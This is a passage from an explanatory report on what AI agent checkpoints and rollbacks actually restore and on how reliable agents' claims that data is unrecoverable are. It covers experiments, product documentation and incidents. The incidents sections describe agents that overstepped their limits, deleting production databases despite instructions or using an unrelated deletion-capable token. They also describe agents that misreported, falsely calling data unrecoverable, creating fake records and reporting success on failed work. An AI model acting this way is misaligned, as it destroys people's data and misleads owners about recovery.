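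A second set of 32 observations covered 16 situations in Git and SQLite, with two texts each. Most programmers use Git to record versions of their code, each called a commit. The draft rated Git's commit tool R1 because a documented command, the soft reset, reverses a commit. This worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the soft reset restored the files and the branch but not the markers showing a merge in progress. Someone who then committed again could record an ordinary change, leaving Git with no record that the two lines had been joined.

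If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command to step back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A guard that first checked which commit was newest stopped the command, so the colleague's commit stayed on the branch.

In SQLite, dropping a table that the agent had just created usually restored the starting state. If the table used automatic row numbering, an empty internal table stayed behind. If someone had added a row in the meantime, that row was lost with the table unless a guard blocked the drop.

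The researchers got better results by saving a row's old value before an update and later writing it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This reversed the agent's update and preserved changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the restore altered nothing.

The browser experiments tested whether text typed into a web page but not submitted could be recovered after the tab closed. Loading the page's address again produced an empty text box in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab recovered the exact text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If the page had saved every keystroke in the browser's local storage, both methods recovered the text in all three browsers. Neither method recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. An agent that tried only the page's address could therefore have reported a draft as lost when reopening the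 tab would have recovered it.

Chromium and Firefox had 46 cases each and Safari had 20, and a second run gave the same outcomes. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference. An empty box shows only that one recovery route failed.

These experiments can't show how often undo procedures fail, because the cases were chosen to test particular claims and near-identical texts add little independent evidence. The experiments also didn't include two writers acting at the same time. In a shop that takes five orders a minute, about 50 would arrive during a ten-minute restore, and the experiments don't test what would happen to them. Still, a single counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to disprove a claim that a soft reset always reverses a commit.

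### The shop's later orders

The 600 new orders are like the later edit to another paragraph: putting the whole 14:00 dump back would erase them.

Missing rows are the easiest part of the loss to notice. Suppose the warehouse has also dispatched 900 of the older orders since 14:00. The restored table would list them as waiting, and staff might pack them again. Customers who ordered after 14:00 have confirmation emails with order numbers that are no longer in the database. The database may give those numbers to other customers unless someone raises the counter it uses to number new records, as GitLab's engineers did after their own restore.

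Restoring the dump only if the table hasn't changed would be safe but useless, because on a busy afternoon the table changes every few seconds. The careful administrator's repair, which copies only the old instructions into the live table, is closer to a three-way merge. If customers have entered new instructions by then, the repair should fill only the blanks, like the conditional update in SQLite. The agent could truthfully have promised this repair at 14:05 if it had also said that the dump contained no instructions for orders placed after it was taken.

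### Messages and secrets

A backup contains only the system state that someone copied. If the shop emails a customer, restoring the shop's database does not remove the email from the customer's mailbox or make a customer who has read it forget it. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes a similar point about a rollback that restores a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

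Withdrawing an email is a borderline case. Some office mail systems let a sender remove an unread message from a colleague's mailbox, which undoes the sending if nobody has seen or copied the message. This works through access to the colleague's mailbox, so a backup of the sender's own files would not help.

Restoring the dump can make matters worse. If the dump predates the shop's record that it sent a message, the restored system may send the message again. The restore may also erase the evidence that the first message went out, which the shop would need to write a correction.

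Secrets raise the same difficulty. If an agent posts a password on a public page, deleting the page doesn't remove copies people have made or make readers forget it. The shop can change the password so that the leaked one stops working, but this doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done. If the shop later restores a database from before the change, the leaked password may start working again. A customer's home address or medical history usually can't be changed like a password. An agent that publishes one and then offers to restore a backup has misunderstood the problem, because restoring data doesn't make it private again.

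## What agent checkpoints and rollback features restore

Many coding agents come with an undo feature. As the agent works, the program that runs it saves checkpoints, which are states the user can roll back to by picking one from a list. An agent that says "you can always rewind" usually means this feature. The claim may be true of a file the agent just edited but false of a database it changed at the same time, because files and databases need different kinds of checkpoint and a product may offer only one.

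### Files, conversations and running programs

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Google's *Checkpointing* describes a feature that users must first switch on. When a user approves a tool that changes files, the program commits all the project's files to a "shadow" Git repository in the user's home directory, separate from the project's own. It also saves the conversation and the tool call that is about to run. The /restore command puts back the files and the conversation and proposes the same tool call again, which the user can run, change or ignore.

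Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, but it keeps earlier versions only of files that the agent changes with its editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, lists three such tools: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. If the agent changes a file by running a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), the checkpoint doesn't record the change, and the user can't rewind it, even if an editing tool could have made the same change.

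Rewind menus often let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. The agent bases its reports on the conversation, so if the user restores only the files, it may describe edits that no longer exist. Google warns that the user may need to tell the model that the files have changed. The opposite mismatch can also occur. According to Kiro's *Rewind*, that coding agent's /rewind command starts a new conversation from an earlier turn but leaves every file on disk unchanged.

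*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve checkpoint systems and sorts them by whether they mainly restore the agent software's own records, the project's files or a whole machine. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps, but no project files. E2B provides sandboxes, which are isolated computers in the cloud. It briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its disk and memory, and can later start a new sandbox from that snapshot. The snapshot includes running programs, which a copy of the files would not capture. This is the broadest of these checkpoints, but if a program was exchanging data with a server elsewhere, the restore brings back only the program's side of the exchange.

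Limits on file size and the number of checkpoints also affect what can be restored. Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues describe, can save the project before it changes a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. Its checkpoints leave out any file larger than 10 MB, and by default it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. A dump of 120,000 orders could easily exceed 10 MB, so if Hermes deleted it, a checkpoint saved just before the deletion might not contain it.

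### Replit and Neon

Copying a large database at every step takes too long. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, avoids this with copy-on-write, which stores each change as an addition and leaves the older data in place. The state at any recent moment therefore stays readable. A branch is a new database that starts from one of those moments. It shares the existing data with the original and needs new space only for later changes.

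Replit uses these branches for its checkpoints. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, a post on Neon's blog, explains what happens when a user opens a checkpoint from three days ago:

1. Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch and the preview connects to it, so nothing the user does there reaches the current database.
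3. Replit loads the matching version of the code, resets the agent's memory to what it held at the time, and runs the old app.
4. If the user decides to roll back, Replit makes the branch the current database.

The preview resembles a restore test because the user can try the old version before giving up the new one. But the branch and the original depend on the same storage, so a storage failure could affect both.

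Code and data have to be restored together. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) warns that old code on a newer database can produce broken queries and mismatched data. Its demonstration takes a database snapshot after every prompt and records in a second database which snapshot belongs to which version of the app. To restore a snapshot, the program sends a request to Neon and waits until each operation is finished, skipped or cancelled. An agent that reported success as soon as the wait ended would report a cancelled restore as completed.

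A Replit app has a development database for building and testing, and a production database. A December 2026 version of Replit's documentation says that rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, and never changes the production database. But an August 2026 version of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a rollback leaves even the development database unchanged unless the user selects it. The same page opens by promising that users "never have to worry about losing" their work. An agent could quote either page accurately and still mislead a user about what a rollback will restore.

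Production data has its own recovery features. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous history of the database, by default for seven days, and can restore it to any second in that period. Users can shorten the period to six hours or switch the feature off, and the more expensive plans allow 28 days. Lengthening the period later doesn't bring back history that has expired. Users on paid plans can also add a full daily backup. A database is archived after 24 hours without access. Its daily backups then stop, and they resume at the next scheduled time after someone connects.

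Suppose the shop kept its orders in a Replit production database. If the owner rolled back at 16:00 to a checkpoint from before the agent dropped the column, the website's code and the test data would return to their earlier state, but the delivery instructions would still be missing. A point-in-time restore to just before 14:05 would recover every instruction, including those for the 25 orders that the 14:00 dump lacks. It would also replace the live data, removing the 575 orders that came in afterwards. Replit warns that after such a restore a user can go to an earlier point but not forward again.

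The same menu has a safer option. Replit can show the tables as they were at an earlier time without changing anything, and someone could copy the old instructions from there into the live table. The claim "Replit can roll this back" is false if it refers to the checkpoint, and although it is true of the restore, restoring would lose 575 orders. The claim also omits the safer option, which the owner would probably want.

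### Four products compared

This table compares what the companies promise in their documentation. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its entries come mainly from a page from July 2025. Support staff wrote in *Cursor 3*, a 2026 thread on the company's forum, that checkpoints still worked the same way.

| What changed | Replit | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
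| Files edited with the agent's tools | Restored | Restored, with exceptions | Restored | Restored |
| Files changed by shell commands | Restored with the rest of the project | Not restored | /rewind: not restored; /restore: returned to the last snapshot | Unclear |
| Databases | Development restored; production needs a separate restore | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| External services | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
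| Retention | No period given for checkpoints; production history 7 days by default | Latest 100 checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days | No period given | Until automatic cleanup, or until the user deletes the chat |

"Not covered" means the documented checkpoint saves something else, usually project files. A small SQLite database stored as a file inside the project might be restored with the other files, but a PostgreSQL database on a server would not.

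Suppose an agent in Claude Code edits a shop's checkout page with its editing tool, renames forty product photos with a shell command, drops a database column and emails a supplier. If it then tells the owner "you can rewind", that is true only of the checkout page. If the agent had used only shell commands, the rewind menu would not include the option to restore files, which appears only when there are tracked edits to reverse.

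Claude Code does not restore every tracked edit. It skips files that are links to files stored elsewhere, and shows a warning with the number skipped. It also usually leaves out edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job. If the main agent delegated the checkout page to a subagent, the owner would probably have to recover the old version from Git.

Gemini CLI has two undo commands. The /rewind command reverses only changes that the agent made with its editing tools. The /restore command returns the whole project to a snapshot, so it can also undo changes that shell commands made after the snapshot. But the program takes snapshots only before file-editing tools run, so /restore cannot recover a file that a shell command deleted before the first snapshot. Google's tutorial *Manage sessions and history* says that rewinding both the conversation and the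 code restores "everything", but Google's own page about /rewind lists limits on what the command restores.

A wider rollback restores more, but it can also erase later writes. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent is inconsistent about how much a rewind reverts. One passage says that it reverts only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. A warning on the same page says that it returns the entire workspace to the snapshot, including manual edits and the results of shell commands. The two passages may describe different versions of the feature, so a user who has edited files by hand needs to know which version is installed before rewinding.

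Individual reports show that checkpoints or other copies of files can still exist when there is no restore option. Cursor offers no restore button in cloud sessions, and a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is deliberate. But in *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, a user who had lost the button in a local session reported finding about 69 checkpoint folders on the computer. The agent could restore files by copying them out of those folders. A reply in *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing* suggested recovering files from the editor's separate local history.

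Cursor stores its checkpoints locally and removes them automatically. They survive a restart of the editor, according to *Checkpoint storage question*, but deleting a chat also deletes its checkpoints. Someone who deletes old chats may not realise that they are losing the ability to use those checkpoints to undo the work done in them. Cursor and Anthropic both advise using Git for permanent history.

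### Agents that rewind their own work

Researchers have also built systems in which the agent itself decides to roll back, but these are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and finds that only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that reverse a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished job, or undo an effect on the outside world, so fewer than 27 do the last of these. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a census, and the count doesn't measure how common undo features are in products.

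*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context (the text the model works from) and its workspace together before each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running those steps again, so it doesn't repeat their effects outside the workspace. It can't undo those effects, including those of network requests, calls to other services and programs running outside the workspace.

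The researchers tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they drew from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, and an agent succeeds only if the final workspace meets all of them. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, the success rate rose from 62.2% for an agent that could only carry on to 87.8% for one that could rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and continued each one both ways. Fifteen succeeded with rewinding, compared with four without it.

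The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. When they restored the agent's context but left the workspace as it was, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below that of the agent that never rewound. This was probably because the agent's restored context didn't include its later changes, while the files still did. When they restored both but left out the note, the success rate was 51.2%, perhaps because the agent repeated its mistakes.

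One task shows the difference between restoring a file and making a substitute for it. Two agents each had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and make a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. The agent that couldn't go back to an earlier state overwrote the six files by running the catalogue program with the wrong setting. It later made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals and the agent failed the task. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, went back to just before it, and finished with the original files intact.

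This is evidence that the system restored those six files. The overall success rates are much weaker evidence of restoration, because the benchmark checks whether the final workspace meets the task's requirements, not whether every file matches the checkpoint. A file not covered by the requirements could come back damaged without affecting the score. Every task can also be solved without rollback, so an agent can succeed without restoring anything.

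Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, focus on when to roll back, how far, and what to remember afterwards. In their method, rollback-induced reflection, the agent can request a rollback but can't carry one out. A reviewer (the same model with different instructions) considers each request and also inspects the work every few steps without being asked. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint from before the cause of the problem. A further step records lessons from the failed attempt.

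The instructions for those notes forbid describing earlier progress as the present situation, because the rollback may have removed it. They also forbid declaring something impossible or absent everywhere, since "a failed search proves only that the examined candidates lacked the target". An agent reporting on lost data would benefit from following both rules.

The researchers used three benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web searches and files. The method's average success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, depending on the model. In the science experiments, with the model DeepSeek-V3, the full method solved 76.75% of tasks. Rollback without the notes solved 69.37%, and the notes without rollback solved 70.48%, so both parts seem to help, at least in this setting.

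These scores again measure finished tasks. In the two simulated worlds, a rollback can mean resetting the simulation and repeating the agent's earlier moves. That is sensible for a game, but on a live system it would repeat the moves' effects on the outside world. For the question-answering tasks, the system restores the agent's files, which the researchers note can't retract an email. More generally, Wu and colleagues found that even a correctly restored checkpoint can conflict with outside state that has since changed, or with lasting effects that the checkpoint does not record.

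### A snapshot before every destructive action

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate program checks every action an agent requests and saves the affected state before anything destructive happens. The paper concludes that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." This claim covers the files, settings and databases that the system manages, but not emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. The paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions of that sort.

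Snapshots taken before an agent acts may not cover everything it changes. The general design calls for a snapshot before database writes, but the account of the working version, OpenParallax, lists only overwriting files, deleting files and changing settings. The program must also know beforehand what an action will change. This is easy when the agent asks to delete one named file, but much harder when it runs a script that works out which files to delete as it goes.

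Snapshots also expire. By default, OpenParallax keeps 100 of them for up to 30 days, so an agent that overwrote 150 files one at a time would push out the snapshots of the first 50, possibly within minutes. Each snapshot holds a whole file, so restoring it would also erase any later writes to that file. OpenParallax prevents the agent from altering snapshots, but if a snapshot is on the same disk as the original, a disk failure could destroy both.

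Whether the claim is true depends on what "domain of control" means. If the domain includes only things that the system has copied in full and still holds, the claim is true but means little more than that saved copies can be restored. If it includes everything the agent's tools can change on the machine, an expired snapshot is enough to refute the claim. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the system can restore a file if it still holds a full copy and the change meets Waghmare and Sufi's other conditions for exact restoration.

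In Fokou's tests of 280 simulated attacks, OpenParallax blocked 98.9% of the harmful actions under its default settings and raised no false alarms. This is evidence that it can prevent damage, but it doesn't settle whether OpenParallax can reverse damage, because a blocked action leaves nothing to restore.

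## When an agent says that data cannot be recovered

After an agent deletes something by mistake, it may tell the user that the data is gone for good. This is much harder to establish than the claim that the data can be recovered. Restoring the shop's delivery instructions once proves that they were recoverable, but a failed attempt shows only that one route failed on one day with one set of permissions. The data is unrecoverable only if every other route would fail too, including routes the agent has never heard of and those that only someone else is allowed to use.

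A restore test can therefore verify a claim that data is recoverable, but it can only refute a claim that data is unrecoverable, because failed attempts alone don't prove that recovery is impossible. The strict view that only an attempted restore verifies a recovery claim needs an exception for claims that data is unrecoverable.

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, recovered deleted family photos after several other routes had failed. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that he had allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to remove temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder of family photos. Because the agent used terminal commands, the photos did not go to the Mac's Trash. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already synced the deletion, and Davidov had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support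 staff then pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored tens of thousands of items. Two months later, the files would no longer have been recoverable this way.

Some claims that data cannot be recovered are well founded. If every surviving copy is encrypted and every copy of the key is gone, an expert can rule out recovery without trying anything. But the expert needs a complete list of the copies, and an agent that can see only one folder and one database can seldom make that list.

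### Stating what failed

An agent can avoid the problem by reporting which recovery methods it tried, what permissions it used and what happened. In the shop example, the agent might write at 14:06: "I queried the delivery instructions with the shop's database account and got an error because the column does not exist. I have not opened the 14:00 dump. I cannot see the hosting company's snapshots and have not asked its support staff."

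The owner can check the first sentence against a log, since it concerns something that has already happened, and can learn from the other sentences what to try next. An owner told only that "the data is gone" has nothing to check against a log and doesn't know what to try next.

The agent's permissions matter because "permission denied", unlike "no such file", leaves open whether the file exists. Some services deliberately return "not found" in both cases so that strangers can't discover what they store, and an agent with a restricted account could easily take this as proof that the file doesn't exist. The exact recovery method matters too. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser experiments, reloading a page lost a draft that reopening the tab recovered.

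An agent can't list the ways to recover data that it doesn't know about, so even a careful report that data cannot be recovered is incomplete. Such a report supports the claim "I have not found a way to recover this", and most agents can't honestly claim more.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit by telling its agent what he wanted, and he had instructed the agent to change nothing without permission. On 18 July he posted on X that it had deleted his database anyway. Fortune reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

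The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He described this in a post of 19 July, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The first claim was about the product, the second about his situation and the third about the agent's own actions. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway, and by his account it worked, which refuted all three claims.

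Replit's documentation gave more reason to expect recovery than its agent did. The Stack (2025) quotes the quick-start guide, which describes a rollback as returning the app to an earlier checkpoint and reversing "any database changes" made since. The article's suggestion that Lemkin should have read the manual seems a little harsh, because the same passage describes the rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", and Lemkin had lost what he regarded as a production database. A careful reader would have had good reason to try the rollback, despite some reason to doubt that it would restore a production database.

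Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post reproduced by NDTV (2025). He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund, promised a postmortem, and wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore of the whole project. The company also began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

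Those changes mostly make deletion less likely, but another addressed the false advice. According to LatestLY, Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation and that Replit would force it to search the documentation in future. That should help with questions about what the product can do, though an agent may still misjudge which database a general rule applies to.

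Replit now restores production data separately from checkpoints, so an agent would be correct to tell a user that rolling back to a checkpoint would not recover that data. The agent would still be wrong to call the data unrecoverable while the production history is available.

Much of this story rests on Lemkin's own posts. Masad independently confirmed the deletion, and his remark about the missing documentation suggests he accepted that the agent's advice was wrong. But what the agent said about rollback is known only through Lemkin's paraphrase, and The Register describes his screenshots as what "appear to be" Replit's messages. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

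Lemkin is also the source for the claim that the rollback worked. Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means that he started the rollback himself. None of these accounts includes a comparison of the restored database with the original. A quick look would not have been enough, because Lemkin says the agent had also created a database of 4,000 records about people who did not exist, and those records could have been mistaken for the real ones.

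### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026.

Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a disk that the hosting company Railway attaches to a customer's program. It used a token, which works like a password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and the volume was deleted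 in nine seconds. The agent had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, but it held the production database.

The volume's backups disappeared with it. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation page, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping the rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as drivers arrived to collect cars. Some recent clients were missing from the restored PocketOS database, but its payment company still had their records and kept billing them.

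When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it apologized and wrote that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Nothing in Crane's post suggests that the agent had looked for a way to recover the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway's staff still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. He suspected that either the answer was no and Railway was working out how to tell him, or Railway had no recovery procedure and was trying to put one together. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) called the destruction "irretrievable".

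On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, because the dashboard used a soft delete, which hides data for a set period before destroying it. A program that deleted the same volume through the API got no such period. Railway kept the backups that customers schedule and also off-site "disaster backups", which it makes to protect itself against fires and hardware failures, whether or not the customer has asked for any backups. The agent's request deleted the volume's entry in Railway's records and the entries attached to it, which made the backups "look unavailable"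 in the dashboard.

Abdelwahab does not say which copy the recovered data came from, but the off-site backups are the most likely source. Crane could not have found them by looking, because the backups were gone according to a documentation page, and a dashboard appeared to confirm it. An agent asked to investigate would have seen the same evidence and might well have reported, in good faith, that no backup survived.

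Railway's noncommittal answer was frustrating for a customer with a business to run, but it was better than confidently saying the data could not be recovered. A more useful answer would have listed the recovery methods its engineers were trying and said when they expected to know.

Railway then extended the dashboard's 48-hour soft delete to volumes deleted through the API, and it now also delays deleting their backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, which announces the change, describes the old API call as removing volumes immediately, "with no recovery path". Yet Railway had just recovered a volume deleted by that call, so the phrase is accurate only if it means that customers could not recover the volume themselves. An agent that took it literally would tell a customer to give up when the customer should be asking Railway for help.

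### The same request, eleven days earlier

On 13 April, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), had made the same API call and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, the customer asked whether the company held any copy from before the deletion, even a raw disk snapshot. A Railway employee replied that the call performs "an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Nobody reported a recovery in the thread, which Railway's software later marked as solved because the conversation had stopped.

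The customer had asked whether another copy existed, but the employee explained what the API call does. The same explanation would have been accurate for PocketOS, which got its data back. PocketOS's recovery doesn't show that this customer's data also survived. Railway may have had no off-site copy of that volume, or only a very old one, and the employee may have looked for one without mentioning it.

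Another Railway customer tried to use the PocketOS case as a precedent. A single database command, DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, had removed all the tables of a children's science education business. The customer, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The reply pinned as the solution explained that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway guards against. It said that this customer's volume was intact and the database had run a valid command, so Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups.

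That reply did not clearly separate what Railway can do from what it is willing to do. Railway can't reverse one command inside a customer's database. But an off-site copy of the volume from the previous night would contain the missing tables, and the reply did not address whether one existed. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the tables from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, its record of recent changes. The thread closed before that attempt succeeded or failed.

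Data can also still exist when the customer cannot reach it. After an outage at Railway in May 2026, siriuswitje (2026) reported in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that Railway's AI agent had swapped a volume holding 433 MiB of data for an empty one. After a week of downtime, a forum reply said that the data was still on the volume and that the fault was a corrupted write-ahead log. It advised the customer to make a backup and then run a repair command, after which nearly all the data would be intact. But the customer's plan did not include backups, and the command would not run under the available user account, so the customer could not follow this advice even if the data was still there.

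### The law professor's notes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) prints a Polish translation of Claude's message, in which it admitted deleting the files by accident and said they could not be restored.

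Baude recovered the deleted files through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, specifies that they came from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access. The model and how it accessed the files are not public, so it is unclear whether the agent could have noticed that Dropbox was in use. Claude's statement "I cannot restore them from here" may well have been true.

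Cross draws the usual lesson that backups should be somewhere the agent can't touch. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly discusses the Replit case and one in which Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files, and similarly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent, because whatever confused it the first time may also spoil the repair. This is good advice, but an agent that can't see the best backups is badly placed to judge whether data is recoverable. Its claim that recovery is impossible therefore deserves less weight the better the owner has protected the copies. Giving the agent a written list of the backups, without the credentials to change them, would avoid most of this problem.

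### Statements and outcomes

| Case | What was claimed about recovery | Route tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin, July 2025 | Replit's agent: rollback is impossible and every version is destroyed | Replit's rollback | Database back, according to Lemkin |
| Railway customer, 13 April 2026 | Railway employee: the deletion is immediate and permanent | None reported | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor's agent: deleting a volume is irreversible. Railway: no answer after 30 hours | Three-month-old backup, then recovery by Railway | Data back, according to Crane and Railway |
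| Volume after outage, May 2026 | Customer: the volume is missing. Forum reply: the data is still there | Repair command, which the customer could not run | Unresolved |
| Dropped tables, 2026 | Forum reply: Railway can do nothing without the customer's own backups | Rebuilding from the write-ahead log | Unknown |
| Baude, November 2026 | Claude: the files cannot be restored | Dropbox's version history | Files back |

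All three agents in the table were wrong, though the Cursor agent's remark was about deleting volumes in general. In each case, someone other than the agent recovered the data. Lemkin started the rollback, Railway's engineers had access to copies that Crane couldn't see, and Baude had a Dropbox account.

### The cost of each error

When an agent wrongly says that data cannot be recovered, people stop trying to recover it. The longer they wait, the greater the harm, because many recovery options expire. iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, while Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and daily backups for six days. If an agent wrongly tells a Railway customer on Friday evening that a volume is gone, and the customer doesn't ask for a second opinion until Monday, the volume may no longer be recoverable.

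False assurance that data can be recovered does harm before a loss, when it leads someone to approve a change they would otherwise have refused or tested. It can also do harm afterward, because an owner who expects a restore may not save the emails and payment records from which the data could be rebuilt.

Suppose that re-creating the shop's lost delivery instructions by hand would take 40 hours, and that trying one more recovery route would take one hour. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is better than 1 in 40, so the owner should be at least 97.5% sure that the route will fail before skipping it.

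Before the change, testing the backup also takes an hour, but the backup will matter only if the change goes wrong, which happens, say, one time in ten. If the backup is bad, the test then saves four hours on average, so it is worth running only if the chance of a bad backup is above 25%. On these numbers, the owner can make the change on a fairly weak assurance that the backup works, but should give up on recovering data only on very strong evidence, because by then something has already gone wrong.

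Testing a backup is worthwhile at a lower chance of failure if the data is worth more or if one test covers many changes. If a loss would mean losing 4,000 hours of work, the test is worth running once the chance of a bad backup exceeds 0.25%. If one test covers ten changes, the original 25% threshold falls to about 2.5%, roughly the same standard as for giving up. GitLab relied on its missing daily dumps for all its work, so being wrong about them did much more harm than being wrong about one file.

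The arithmetic leaves out the harm a recovery attempt can do. A rollback can erase later writes, and continued use of a disk can overwrite deleted data that was still readable. The customer who had lost the tables sensibly copied the database's files before trying to recover them. Railway's ordinary restore procedure includes a similar precaution. It attaches the backup as a new volume and keeps the old one, detached, so the earlier data is still there if the restore turns out badly.

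When an agent says that data is gone, the data's owner should usually save the current state, find out which recovery methods have a deadline, and ask whoever runs the storage whether the data can be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

### What publicised cases leave out

All three claims were false, but that does not mean agents are usually wrong when they say data cannot be recovered. People share stories in which an agent says recovery is impossible and the data is then recovered, but nobody writes an article when an agent correctly reports that a scratch file is gone. Even when a loss is serious and lasting, the press covers the loss and may have no reason to mention what the agent predicted. Coverage of the Swedish reality show, including Tom's Hardware's, was about the lost edit and who had deleted it.

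There is also a bias in the other direction. If a user believes a false claim that data cannot be recovered and doesn't try to recover it, nobody discovers the error. Lemkin's case is known only because he ignored the advice and tried anyway.

Publicity can also affect the outcome. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of finding the deletion, and his later post drew wide attention. We don't know whether Railway would have made the same effort for a customer with no audience. When recovery requires another company's engineers, it depends partly on whether they are willing to spend a weekend on it.

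Calculating a meaningful error rate would require a complete set of data losses, a record of what the agent said about each one at the time, and a determined attempt to recover the data in every case, including those where the agent had said there was no point. Researchers could do this in a laboratory, using disposable systems in which they had planted the surviving copies themselves.

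## Whether a false recovery claim is an error, a guess or a lie

An agent that wrongly reports a backup may have checked and drawn the wrong conclusion, may not have checked at all, or may have seen the backup fail. The backup is missing in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer tool output helps an agent that misreads its evidence, and a required check helps one that guesses. Neither helps much if the agent saw the backup fail and reported success anyway.

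A claim is false if the system is not in the state the claim describes. It is unsupported if the agent's information does not establish it, even if it happens to be true. A lie, as used here, is a claim that contradicts the agent's own information. An error is a false claim that isn't a lie.

Suppose the shop's agent reports that the dump is saved:

| What the agent had seen | The file | The claim |
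|---|---|---|
| The dump ended without an error and a listing showed the file | Present | True and supported |
| The same, but another program has since deleted the file | Missing | False, an honest error |
| Nothing after the dump started | Present | Unsupported, true by luck |
| Nothing after the dump started | Missing | Unsupported and false |
| A "disk full" message, and no file in the folder | Missing | A lie |

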